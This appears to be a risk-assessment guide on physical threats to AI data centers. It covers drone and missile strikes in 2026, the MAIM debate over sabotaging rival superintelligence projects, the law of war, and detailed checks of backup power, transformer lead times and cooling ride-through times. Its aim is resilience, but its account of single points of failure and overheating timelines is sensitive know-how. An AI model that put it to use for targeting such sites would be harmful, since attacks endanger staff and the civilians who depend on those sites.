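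States can also do damage without admitting it. Vogt and Kollars think Russia may use gray-zone attacks, meaning hostile acts short of open war, against data centers in northern Europe. Several are under construction in Norway, including an 840-megawatt Google campus. Sabotage is a more plausible peacetime threat to such a site than a missile strike.

An invader might prefer to capture a site intact. Vogt and Kollars suggest that China could try to seize AI data centers in southern Taiwan during an invasion. That aim would make a deliberate strike on the buildings less likely, but the fighting could still cut their power or communications.

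Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centers can do very little about a bomb from a fighter jet (*Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, 2026). For an attack by a state's air force, the owner mainly plans to keep services running elsewhere, and defending the site is the government's job.

### A small group with commercial drones

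The chance of a drone attack on a US data center is "extremely low but not impossible", according to Network World's *War in Middle East raises concerns about physical data center security* (2026). John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost Solutions told the outlet that he worries more about employees with access to the equipment, and about vehicles carrying explosives or ramming the site. He also said operators have kept some break-ins quiet, so the public record may understate the threat from intruders.

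There is more evidence of hostility toward data centers than of drone attacks on them. Bloomberg Government reports that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data center, and that the FBI has increased its contact with operators. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that foreign states could use propaganda to inflame local anger at data centers and the power and water projects that serve them. Vogt and Kollars expect terrorist groups to see the sites as symbols of the West.

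Small drones carry much less than the long-range drones that states use, so it is reasonable to plan for losing one or a few pieces of outdoor equipment. Spare units may cover that loss, unless the equipment is a single point of failure.

### Damage from a strike on something else

The damage to AWS's Bahrain site on March 1 may have been unintended. RUSI attributes it to debris from a nearby strike, while Just Security says it is unclear whether the drone missed the data center or was attacking something else. However, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the site was deliberate.

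An assessor should look at what is near the site, because a site with no military customers and no threats against it can still be at high risk next to a port, an air base or an arms factory. At Sasovo, for example, the intended target may have been the factory and not Yandex's data center. The assessment should also cover the substations and cables that serve the site, because an attacker may want to cut power to a whole city.

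### How far the 2026 experience carries over

Several analysts see the strikes as a sign of a wider danger. Kahn reports that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called the Gulf attacks "a harbinger of what's to come" and said such attacks would not be limited to the Middle East. Jarnecki and Sylvia expect other countries to follow Iran's example. Martin argues that the attacks on Yandex revealed a risk to AI infrastructure worldwide.

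Before the first strike, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* had urged the US government to designate the most important clusters as "National Compute Nodes" and protect them like ports and air bases. It noted that Pentagon networks depend on the same commercial servers and power supplies as private companies do.

Bekisz doesn't consider air attack the main threat to American sites, and Vogt and Kollars think geography still protects them from most attacks. When Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested missile defense for data centers, he was talking about those in the Middle East.

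Much of this disagreement comes from treating vulnerability and likelihood as one question. A chiller in Virginia is no tougher than one in Dubai, so what the strikes showed about damage and repairs applies almost everywhere. As evidence of how likely an attack is, the strikes are relevant mainly to places within reach of a state at war. Those places could include parts of Europe if Russia's war spread. Bases that support a war elsewhere could also draw attacks on their host countries, as they did in the Gulf. The 2026 strikes give little reason to expect a peacetime missile attack on the American mainland.

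### Why an attacker might choose a site for its AI

No public evidence shows that anyone attacked a data center in 2026 to stop AI training, but AI makes some sites more attractive targets. According to Kahn, news organizations reported that the US military used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the Iran war. An enemy that cannot reach the people using such a system may still be able to attack the computers running it.

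Just Security notes that US rules generally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on its bases, but AI responds faster when it runs close to its users. A data center in the Gulf is therefore more likely to help run military AI than to store secret files. No public evidence shows that the damaged AWS sites did either for the US military.

*AI Sovereignty* predicts that the data centers that train or run military AI will become plausible targets, much as airfields and missile silos were during the Cold War. It says attackers may also want to damage industries that depend on AI research, such as biochemistry and advanced materials.

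An attacker's motive can also be economic or political. Gulf states have spent heavily to attract American technology companies, and Jarnecki and Sylvia argue that the strikes undermined the region's reputation as a safe place to invest. An attack on these companies might also hurt the US stock market, because they account for much of its growth.

AI chips can be hard to replace as well. Martin notes that Russia will struggle to find substitutes for the American chips in Yandex's supercomputers. A country under export restrictions has more to lose from a strike on a GPU cluster than one that can order new chips.

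### Sabotage to stop a rival's AI

A state might also attack because it fears what a rival's AI will become. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes this argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A country that alone controlled such a system could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. The paper argues that rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that this threat would deter any country from racing ahead.

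The strategy is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It starts with measures such as spying, covert sabotage of training runs and cyberattacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the strategy treats physical attacks on data centers as a last resort. *Refining MAIM*, by the AI safety research institute MIRI, discusses a related idea, an international agreement to halt AI development whose members would be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike.

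Critics say it is unclear what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI improves in small steps, none as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated AI research would be a usable red line. They add that deterrence can work without exact red lines, and that states can clarify their red lines through talks.

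States may also struggle to see what a rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold warns in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that they could miss a real danger or attack a harmless project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) fear in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that their proposals for inspections and communication would reduce it.

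The threat may also be hard to believe. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. His objection is weaker if only a few sites can train the most advanced models. Wildeford and Delaney raise a harder problem. The US has said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a rival might not dare to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American position as proof that vague threats can deter, but this supports their critics, because the American threat would deter the saboteur too.

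Even a successful strike might only delay a country's AI development. Wildeford and Delaney note that the country could rebuild, move its training elsewhere or put data centers underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think that today's sites are too large and hot to bury easily, and that the threat of attack would still slow a rival by forcing it to spend money on protection. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that large data centers will become less necessary as methods improve. It also warns that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence will depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

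MAIM's supporters want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead recommends that states hide, disperse and harden AI infrastructure, and promise not to attack first. Mazarr's advice is better against drones and accidental damage, because those dangers exist whatever rivals think about superintelligence.

Estimates of the likelihood of a preventive attack vary widely, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) observes. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low. It found that a country protecting its monopoly on advanced AI is more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly. If so, the runner-up's data centers may be at greater risk than the leader's. Mazarr saw little sign in early 2026 that either the American or the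 Chinese government was thinking in terms of MAIM. For now, it is mainly the largest AI training sites that should plan for deliberate sabotage of this kind, and covert attacks would probably come before missiles.

### What the law of war allows

The law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects, so an attacker may lawfully target a data center only if it is a military objective. It is one if its nature, location, current use or intended future use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time.

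According to Just Security, a data center that stores military intelligence or runs military AI would meet the first condition. A contract between the owner and an army is not enough, because the site itself must serve the military, and neither is having trained a military model in the past. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the site as civilian. An army cannot lawfully bomb a data center to find out what it does, though Iranian media described this as the purpose of the AWS strikes.

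Once military use meets both conditions, the whole building can become a military objective, even if most of its users are civilians. The attacker must still take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. The proportionality rule also forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

States and lawyers disagree about what counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel do not count damage to civilian servers inside a building that is a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, and would expect the attacker to consider narrower options, such as a cyber operation. On either view, foreseeable deaths from the loss of medical services count, but the inconvenience of losing access to a banking app does not. If the military has copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one site brings less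 advantage and is harder to justify.

Moffet and Travers (2026) argue in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that a physical strike on a shared data center risks being indiscriminate because it cannot hit only the military servers, and that Iran's attacks were probably war crimes. Just Security says the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or planned military use, but that there is too little public information to be certain. The digital rights group SMEX says data centers should not be lawful targets, and that governments and operators must take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets.

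Legal protection alone is a poor reason to lower a site's risk rating. According to another Just Security article, published in July, attacks on targets that are not clearly military had become increasingly common in the Russia-Ukraine war.

Governments also have a duty to protect civilians from attacks on military targets, as far as feasible. They can keep military computing in separate buildings, as South Korea does with its defense data center, or at least away from sites that serve hospitals and banks. An operator can help by tracking which of its sites host military work. But separation discourages an attack only if the attacker knows about it and believes it, and cloud companies rarely disclose which customers use which building.

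## Checking the electricity supply from transformers to generators

All four planning cases can cut off a site's electricity, even if the attack hits only a substation several kilometers away. An assessor can check the supply in the order it would run out. The UPS lasts seconds or minutes, and the generators last until the on-site fuel runs out. After that, the site depends on fuel deliveries or on grid repairs, which can take from hours to years.

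### From the UPS to the generators

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the power grid in the United States and much of Canada. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) describes the main types of uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A central battery UPS typically supplies 2 to 5 megawatts. Some operators instead put small battery units in the racks, each supplying 3 to 4 kilowatts. A rotary UPS stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which carries the load while a diesel engine starts.

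Batteries generally last minutes and flywheels only seconds. The assessor should compare this ride-through time with how long the generators actually take to start and accept the load, allowing for at least one failed start. The assessor needs current battery figures rather than those from the day of installation, because batteries lose capacity with age and drain faster if the operator has since added racks.

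The UPS may not power the cooling system. If it doesn't, the pumps and fans stop until the generators take over, while the chips keep producing heat. The computers can then overheat and shut down even if their own power is never interrupted.

A battery UPS normally switches back to the grid by itself once the voltage recovers, but staff usually have to switch a rotary UPS back by hand. A site with a rotary UPS could therefore burn diesel for hours after a disturbance that lasted a fraction of a second.

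Firefighters may also shut off generators that work perfectly, as they did at the AWS site in the UAE.

### How long the fuel lasts

Fuel autonomy is how long the generators can run on the fuel already at the site. It equals the usable fuel divided by the amount the generators burn per hour.

A hypothetical site that draws 100 megawatts, including its cooling, would need about 27,000 liters of diesel an hour to run on generators, because large generators burn roughly 270 liters per megawatt-hour. If its tanks hold 1 million liters but the pumps can't reach the last 100,000, the usable fuel would last about 33 hours. The table shows how much that figure depends on the circumstances.

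| Situation | Usable fuel | Load | Fuel lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks full | 900,000 liters | 100 MW | 33 hours |
| Tanks 70 percent full | 600,000 liters | 100 MW | 22 hours |
| Tanks full, but a quarter of them lost | 675,000 liters | 100 MW | 25 hours |
| Tanks full, most training paused | 900,000 liters | 40 MW | 83 hours |

AI sites can often cut their load more than other data centers can. An operator can save a checkpoint, pause training and keep the remaining power for inference, storage and networks. The 83-hour figure assumes the operator also turns off surplus generators, because lightly loaded diesel engines burn more fuel per megawatt-hour.

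Refueling the example site at full load would take about 22 deliveries a day by large tanker trucks, each carrying about 30,000 liters. Roads may be closed during an attack, and hospitals may need the same fuel. A supply contract gives little assurance of delivery if the supplier's depot has no backup power or if other customers have priority.

The largest site that Epoch AI tracks has an estimated peak load of 1,240 megawatts. Backing up that full load with diesel generators would burn about 11 truckloads of fuel an hour. This fuel demand probably helps explain why many of the largest AI sites have generators for only part of their load.

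### What happened when substations failed

On the night of March 20, 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. The resulting power cut affected 71,655 customers and closed Heathrow Airport. Police found no evidence of an attack, but a fire started by a strike could spread damage in much the same way.

According to NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), the official review by Britain's electricity system operator, the North Hyde substation had three transformers connecting it to the transmission grid. Two were in use and one was on standby. When one of the transformers in use caught fire, the standby unit took over automatically and nobody lost power. But the fire damaged the control wiring of the transformer next to it, and may also have caused a short circuit across one of that transformer's insulators. This second transformer shut down 28 minutes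 after the first. The standby unit was more than 30 meters away and undamaged, but it stopped too because it drew power through the same circuit as the second transformer.

The two older transformers stood close together with no fire wall between them, and their fire suppression system had been out of order since at least 2022. Firefighters arrived within six minutes of the first call but couldn't start fighting the fire for another six hours, because engineers first had to isolate the high-voltage equipment. Moisture in an insulator probably caused the fire. A test had found the moisture in 2018, but the owner, National Grid, had not acted on the result.

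Heathrow had three separate supply points and lost only one. But critical systems depended on that one, and engineers had to transfer them to the other two by hand. The airport had expected the transfer to take 10 to 12 hours, and all its terminals had power again after about 11. Airlines canceled more than 1,300 flights, according to IET's *Heathrow blackout traced to long standing unaddressed substation fault*. A data center with two grid connections has the same weakness if it can't switch quickly between them.

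Three large data centers also lost their grid supply but kept running on generators. The local network company asked them to stay disconnected, or draw no more than 1 megawatt each, until the undamaged transformer was back in service about 25 hours after the outage began. The company had restored power to all its household customers in half that time by rerouting electricity from neighboring substations. The links to those substations had limited capacity, which is probably why the data centers had to wait. After 25 hours on generators, the example site would have had about eight hours of fuel left, or none if it had lost a quarter of its tanks.

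Repairs took much longer than restoring the supply. Three months after the fire, two of the three transformers were still offline. National Grid planned to return the less damaged one to service that summer and to install a replacement for the burned one by early 2026.

In April 2013, gunfire disabled 17 large transformers at the Metcalf substation in California and caused more than $15 million in damage, according to ASIS International's *Utility Attacks* (2014). Repairs took 27 days, according to Police1's *Rifleman Sabotages Pacific Gas and Electric Station*. That is far too little time to build 17 new large transformers, so most of the damage must have been repairable. Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) calls the attack a turning point for grid security, and mandatory standards for protecting critical substations followed.

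An assessor should record both the repair time and the replacement time for every important transformer. Repair may take a few weeks, but the assessor should use the replacement time if a fire could destroy the unit.

### Why replacements take so long

Manufacturers make an average of only about 1.3 large transformers of each design, according to *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a US Energy Department presentation. A spare from another site may therefore have the wrong voltage, size or connections. The United States has few manufacturers of large transformers. The largest units weigh about 400 tons, so moving one requires special vehicles and a route with strong enough bridges.

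Copper and the special steel used in transformer cores are also scarce, according to pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) projects that copper will be the first material to limit US supply, starting in 2027. It estimates that data center transformers contain about four times as much copper as conventional ones of the same capacity.

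Yao and Dvorkin's model projects that, if electricity demand grows quickly, the United States will be short of about 28.5 percent of the transformers, UPS units and similar equipment it needs by 2030. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) puts the shortfall for transformers alone at nearly 15 percent. Manufacturers keep much of their production data private, so Yao and Dvorkin estimated supply from the availability of materials. Their model is better evidence of a continuing shortage than of its exact size.

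Switchgear is usually quicker to replace than transformers, but manufacturers build much of it to order for a site's voltage, layout and maximum fault current. A site can't safely use a new transformer without working switchgear.

Published lead times vary widely. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives averages from the second quarter of 2025, while Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives minimums for 2026. For gas turbines, *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) cites a May 2025 S&P Global report.

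| Equipment | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie, 2025 |
| Transformers that connect power plants to the grid | 143 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie, 2025 |
| Most power transformers | More than 12 months | Rystad Energy, 2026 |
| The largest power transformers | More than 24 months | Rystad Energy, 2026 |
| High-capacity transformers, longest waits | Up to 4 years | pv magazine, 2026 |
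| Switchgear | 44 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie, 2025 |
| Gas turbines, longest waits | Up to 7 years | *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, citing S&P Global, 2025 |

A site owner with no spare main transformer and no reserved place in a factory's schedule can reasonably plan for a wait of two to four years. The wait may shorten, since Rystad Energy expected manufacturers to open much new capacity in 2026. The smaller transformers inside a data center may be easier to find. Power Magazine reports that Wood Mackenzie modeled a 10 percent US shortfall in distribution transformers for 2025, compared with 30 percent for large ones. But Pereira notes that distribution transformers come in more than 80,000 configurations and that their delivery times have grown from months to years.

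In an emergency, an owner may get a replacement transformer sooner than average. Some buyers refurbish old transformers or pay extra for a factory slot, and National Grid expected to replace its burned transformer in about a year. A big utility has more ways to speed up a replacement than a single data center does. After a series of attacks on a country's grid, data centers would also compete with utilities for the same equipment, and governments would probably put the utilities first.

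Lead times for diesel generators depend heavily on their size and manufacturer, so the assessor should ask for a dated quote. Rented generators can cover a small shortfall in supply. One of the smaller network companies affected by the North Hyde fire rented some for its customers, but the example site would need about 50 two-megawatt units to replace its whole supply.

### On-site gas, batteries and partial backup

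AI companies often want power sooner than the grid can provide it. Song and colleagues report that new data centers in Amsterdam and Tokyo take about 10 years from planning to connection. Many developers therefore plan to generate their own electricity, usually from natural gas.

Gas generators let a campus keep running when the grid fails, and a pipeline can fuel them without hundreds of tanker trucks. However, the campus then depends on the pipeline and the equipment that controls its pressure. Few sites can store much gas, so losing the pipeline stops the generators unless they can also burn a stored fuel such as diesel. If the campus has no grid connection, its gas plant is the main supply and needs its own backup.

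Turbines are also hard to replace. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. When buyers order that far ahead, a site that loses a turbine is unlikely to find an unsold one. Several smaller generators, spread out and with separate controls, are less efficient than one large turbine, but a single strike is less likely to stop them all.

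Large batteries respond almost instantly, need no fuel deliveries and can smooth the sudden swings in an AI cluster's demand, but they are poorly suited to long outages. Running the example site for four hours would take 400 megawatt-hours of storage, and matching its 33 hours of diesel would take 3,300. Batteries are therefore good for covering short interruptions or shutting a cluster down in an orderly way. They are also a fire hazard, so placing them beside the generators creates a new risk that one fire could disable both.

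Some companies accept less than full backup power for their GPUs, as Microsoft did at one site. This saves money and construction time and reduces the amount of diesel stored near the buildings, but any grid failure stops the GPUs. That can be sensible for training, which can restart from a checkpoint, but it is much riskier for inference that a hospital or an army relies on. Even a training site should have backup power for storage, networks, controls and enough cooling to shut down safely.

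Full backup protects a site during a grid outage of hours or days, but few sites could run on diesel until a new main transformer arrived. The example site would burn about 580 million liters over the average wait of 128 weeks. For a site with a single main transformer, a compatible spare stored well away from it would help more than another day's fuel.

### What a sudden loss of load does to the grid

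Power plants have to produce as much electricity as people are using at each moment. If a large load suddenly disconnects, the plants briefly produce too much. Their generators speed up, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal level, 60 hertz in North America. The voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. If either goes too high, it can damage equipment or cause more of the grid to disconnect.

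Data centers have switched to backup power several times without losing any computing. On July 10, 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States caused six brief voltage drops in 82 seconds. Nearby data centers moved about 1,500 megawatts of load to backup power, although no utility equipment had disconnected them. The grid frequency rose only slightly, to 60.047 hertz, but the voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to bring it down.

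NERC found that much of the load loss came from a protective system that counts voltage disturbances. A typical setting moves the site to backup power after three disturbances within a minute and keeps it there until staff switch it back. About 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at the third voltage drop and stayed off the grid for hours.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, according to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and many neighboring states. After a mechanical failure took one line out of service, data centers disconnected 2,970 megawatts of demand. The resulting rise in voltage led others to disconnect another 1,099 megawatts. Demand on the grid fell by about 3,800 megawatts, the largest loss of this kind in PJM's history. Its operators reduced generation and regained control of the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, inside the 30-minute limit.

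PJM could absorb the loss partly because of its size. The loss was just under 4 percent of its total load that morning, which was almost 100,000 megawatts. A site drawing 1,240 megawatts would account for about 1 percent of PJM's load, but more than 12 percent of the load on a grid carrying 10,000 megawatts. Suddenly losing a giant campus is therefore much more dangerous for a small national grid or one that war has already damaged.

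A strike on a power line could move dozens of undamaged data centers to their generators at once, and they would then compete for the same fuel deliveries. If they all reconnected together, the sudden return of thousands of megawatts of demand could pull grid frequency and voltage too low. NERC recommends that grid operators agree with large sites in advance on how quickly they will reconnect.

Engineers disagree about what is wrong. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centers were too sensitive to voltage and had disconnected too early. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an AWS engineer writing in a personal capacity, argues that each site's settings made sense on their own but nobody had coordinated them with the utilities. Companies also copied the same designs from campus to campus, so their equipment reacted the same way at the same moment. Savalia's explanation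 fits the 2024 event better, because most of that loss came at the third disturbance, not the first.

Texas rules that took effect in August 2026 require large loads to stay connected through brief disturbances. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for data centers and similar loads by December 31, 2026, though PJM doesn't expect the standards on staying connected until 2027. Such rules should reduce needless use of backup fuel, but they also require a site's equipment to tolerate larger voltage swings. Savalia warns that some existing data centers can't do this without major changes.

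### Questions that show whether backup is real

A diagram marked "2N" shows what the designer intended, which may not be how the site would behave after a strike. The assessor should ask these questions on site and check the answers against test records:

- **Do the main and backup systems share a room, yard or cable route?** The assessor should trace every connection back to the grid, since the standby transformer at North Hyde failed because of a shared circuit.
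- **Do the generators share fuel equipment?** Separate tanks offer little protection if one pump or pipe supplies every engine.
- **Do they share controls?** A fault in one controller could prevent all the generators from starting. Staff should be able to start each one and connect it by hand.
- **When did the generators last carry the site's full load?** A monthly test without load mainly shows that the engines start. A better test disconnects the grid and runs the computers and cooling for several hours, long enough to reveal overheating or a weak fuel pump. It needs repeating if the load has grown.
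- **How much usable fuel is there today?** The answer should come from a current reading, not the size of the tanks, and should include how often the operator tests the fuel for water and contamination.
- **Who will deliver more, and by what route?** The operator should know how many trucks the supplier can send each day and which customers it serves first.
- **Can firefighters isolate one area without shutting off every generator?** The operator should agree on this with the fire department before an emergency.
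- **Who can switch the site back to the grid?** If the job needs someone on site, the plan should cover what happens when the building is unsafe to enter.
- **Which spares does the operator already own?** For each transformer and set of switchgear, the record should say where the spare is, whether it fits and who can move and install it.

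## Checking the cooling and how fast the racks overheat

A site with backup power for its computers can still lose them to heat. An assessor needs to know how long each part of the cooling system can stop before the racks shut down, and how long that part takes to restart.

### What happens when the cooling stops

If any stage of the cooling stops, from the coolant in the racks to the outdoor fans, heat builds up in the liquid and metal still connected to the chips. The closer the failure is to the chips, the less liquid and metal there is to absorb the heat, and the sooner the racks shut down.

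If the outdoor fans stop but everything else keeps running, the chillers can't get rid of their heat, and their refrigerant pressure climbs until safety controls switch them off. The pumps keep circulating the water, which gets warmer with every pass and soon warms the coolant in the racks. At a set temperature, the chips slow down to produce less heat. If they keep getting hotter, they switch off, and the operator loses any work since the last checkpoint.

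The table gives rough times for a fully loaded, liquid-cooled site.

| What stops | What can still absorb the heat | Time until racks slow down or shut off |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor fans, cooling towers or chillers | The building's whole water loop and any storage tank | About a minute, or half an hour or more with a large tank |
| Pumps in the building's water loop | The smaller loop of coolant that serves the racks | Tens of seconds |
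| Pumps in the coolant distribution unit | The chips, the metal plates on them and the liquid standing in the plates | Seconds or less |

### Calculating the heating rate

A simple formula gives the speed at which something warms when it can't release its heat:

heating rate = power ÷ (mass × specific heat)

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a material by one degree Celsius, which is about 4,186 joules for water. A watt is one joule per second. Engineers give temperature differences in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius.

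If 1 megawatt of chips releases its heat into 1,000 liters (1,000 kilograms) of water, the water warms by 1,000,000 / (1,000 × 4,186), or about 0.24 K per second. At that rate, it warms by 10 K in about 42 seconds.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies the same formula to a single 5-kilowatt computer module weighing 25 kilograms. The example is about computers in space, but the physics is the same. The module warms at 0.4 K per second and uses up a 25 K margin in about a minute. The paper concludes that hardware must cut the power within a few seconds at most, because moving the work to other machines takes too long to protect the chips.

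Individual chips can overheat much faster than a whole unit. If the coolant stopped flowing, a hypothetical 1-kilowatt chip attached to half a kilogram of copper would warm by about 5 K per second and use up a 30 K margin in about six seconds. In *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*, Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, puts the time at under a second for some high-power chips. That is possible for a chip already running near its temperature limit, since the silicon itself holds very little heat, but the figure is best treated as a worst case.

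Partial damage to the cooling leaves much more time before the racks overheat. If some cooling still works, the power in the formula is only the heat that the remaining cooling can't remove. A hall that produces 10 megawatts of heat and has 9 megawatts of cooling left warms as slowly as it would with a 1-megawatt load and no cooling. Staff can stop the warming by cutting the computing load by a tenth, so the operator should decide in advance which jobs to pause first.

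The temperature margin matters as much as the amount of water. If a site supplies NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks with coolant at 30°C, it has a margin of 15 K below their 45°C limit, or about 63 seconds in the 1-megawatt example. A site that supplies it at 43°C to save energy has about 8 seconds. Warm-water cooling can therefore lengthen or shorten the ride-through time, depending on how close to the limit the operator keeps the coolant.

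### What the estimate leaves out

The formula assumes that the pumps keep running and mix the water evenly. In practice, the water mixes unevenly, so the racks nearest a failure can get hot while the average temperature still looks safe. The pumps also add some heat. NVIDIA's coolant is a quarter propylene glycol, an antifreeze, according to *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, and this mixture absorbs about 5 percent less heat per kilogram than pure water. For these reasons, the racks overheat sooner than the formula estimates.

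Other effects left out of the estimate lengthen the time to overheat. Pipes, metal plates and servers absorb heat too, and some heat escapes into the room. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) includes these effects in a fuller equation, which takes the heat the chips produce and subtracts the heat lost to the room and the heat the coolant removes. Chips also produce less heat once they slow down.

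The simple formula is good enough to show whether a site has seconds, minutes or hours before its racks overheat. An operator choosing a tank or setting a shutdown alarm needs a detailed simulation, preferably one that engineers have checked against a live test.

### Why the pumps need a UPS

Air-cooled halls can also heat up quickly. One megawatt of servers in a hall with 1,500 cubic meters of air would warm that air by 10°C in about 18 seconds if nothing else absorbed the heat. The servers, racks and walls absorb much of it, so the same rise often takes minutes. Vertiv gives a rise of 10°C in under 30 seconds when mechanical cooling stops, which is plausible for a dense hall but near the fast end of the range.

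Air-cooled servers have an important advantage in a power failure because their internal fans run on the same UPS as the chips. Air keeps moving across the chips even after the chillers stop. A liquid-cooled GPU rack depends on pumps outside it, so its coolant stops moving if those pumps have no UPS.

The pumps can stop even without a power cut. According to Vertiv, a voltage dip of 10 to 15 percent can trip the electronic drives that control pumps and fans, while the computers usually keep running. A strike on a distant power line can cause a dip like this, so it could stop the cooling at sites that were not hit.

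Vertiv says most liquid cooling systems have no dedicated backup power, but it sells that backup, so the assessor should check the claim at each site. The assessor can do this easily by confirming that a UPS powers the pumps on both sides of the coolant distribution unit and their controls. If coolant keeps circulating only in the racks' own loop, it soon gets too hot. A loop holding 100 liters for each 227-kilowatt rack would warm by 10 K in about 18 seconds.

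A UPS can also become a single point of failure for the cooling. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, a UPS failure in 2025 stopped all the chillers and water pumps, and the data center overheated until staff began shutting down computers. When the laboratory wrote its slides on the incident, it did not yet know why all three of its sets of cooling equipment had stopped. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) recommends redundant power connections for each coolant distribution unit. The assessor should trace those connections to check that they lead to separate UPS units.

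### How much time stored cold water provides

Chillers use far more power than pumps, so running them on batteries is expensive. A common alternative is a thermal store, a tank of chilled water that the pumps can circulate while the chillers are off.

A 500-cubic-meter tank holds 500,000 kilograms of water. If the water can warm by 10 K before it is too hot to use, it can absorb about 21 billion joules, enough to cool a 10-megawatt hall for about 35 minutes. That is long enough to start generators and restart chillers, or to save checkpoints and shut down in an orderly way. If the operator paused enough work to cut the heat to 4 megawatts, the same tank would last nearly an hour and a half.

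The tank would last only three and a half minutes at a site producing 100 megawatts of heat. Stored water can't replace chillers that an attack has destroyed, since even the 10-megawatt hall would need more than 20,000 cubic meters of water to get through a day.

*Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) describes a simulation by the engineering firm Cundall of a complete loss of grid power at a data center with chilled water. With neither a UPS for the cooling equipment nor a storage tank, temperatures passed industry limits within seconds. Putting the pumps and indoor fans on a UPS delayed the rise. Adding storage helped most, and with enough of it, the water reaching every coolant distribution unit stayed within limits throughout the failure.

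Cundall compared its simulated temperatures for the thermal storage tank with measurements from a live test, and they matched within 0.2°C. That is good evidence for how such a tank behaves in a power failure, although Cundall sells this kind of modeling. The test didn't involve broken pipes or missing chillers. The same strike could also damage a tank beside the chillers, so the tank's position matters as much as its size.

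### Why undamaged chillers can take minutes to restart

When power returns, a chiller can't immediately return to full output. Its controls have to start up, the pumps have to get water moving through it, and the pressure inside the compressor has to settle before the motor runs. This typically takes several minutes, and the computers may have kept running on batteries and heating the water in the meantime.

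James Wild of Cundall says very warm water can then shut the chiller down again a few minutes after it starts, by raising the pressure in the evaporator, the part that absorbs heat from the water. He says this has happened in Sydney but doesn't name the operator. His description fits Microsoft's cloud outage there in August 2023, when a dip in grid voltage shut down chillers that staff then struggled to restart.

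A thermal store helps to prevent this by keeping the water cool until the chillers are ready. Honeywell and other equipment makers sell storage for this purpose; Honeywell's product is called the *Thermal Response Module*. Without storage, staff can reduce the computing load before they restart the chillers. The assessor should ask how long a restart takes with hot water in the pipes, because a test that begins at normal temperature can give a much shorter time. The assessor should also ask whether staff can restart the chillers remotely, because the fire department may not let them near the machines.

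Staff should restart the racks in stages too. Racks that share a coolant distribution unit also share its limited pump capacity, and *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* warns that opening a valve too quickly can send a damaging pressure surge through the pipes. A site should keep its own supply of coolant to refill the system after a leak, because Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) advises staying with one manufacturer's coolant and the correct mix of additives.

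### Comparing cooling designs

The design of the cooling system determines how much equipment stands in the open and what the site needs to restart it.

| Design | What stands outside | Water it needs | Restart after power returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chillers | The chillers and their fans | Very little once the pipes are full | Several minutes; hot water can stop them again |
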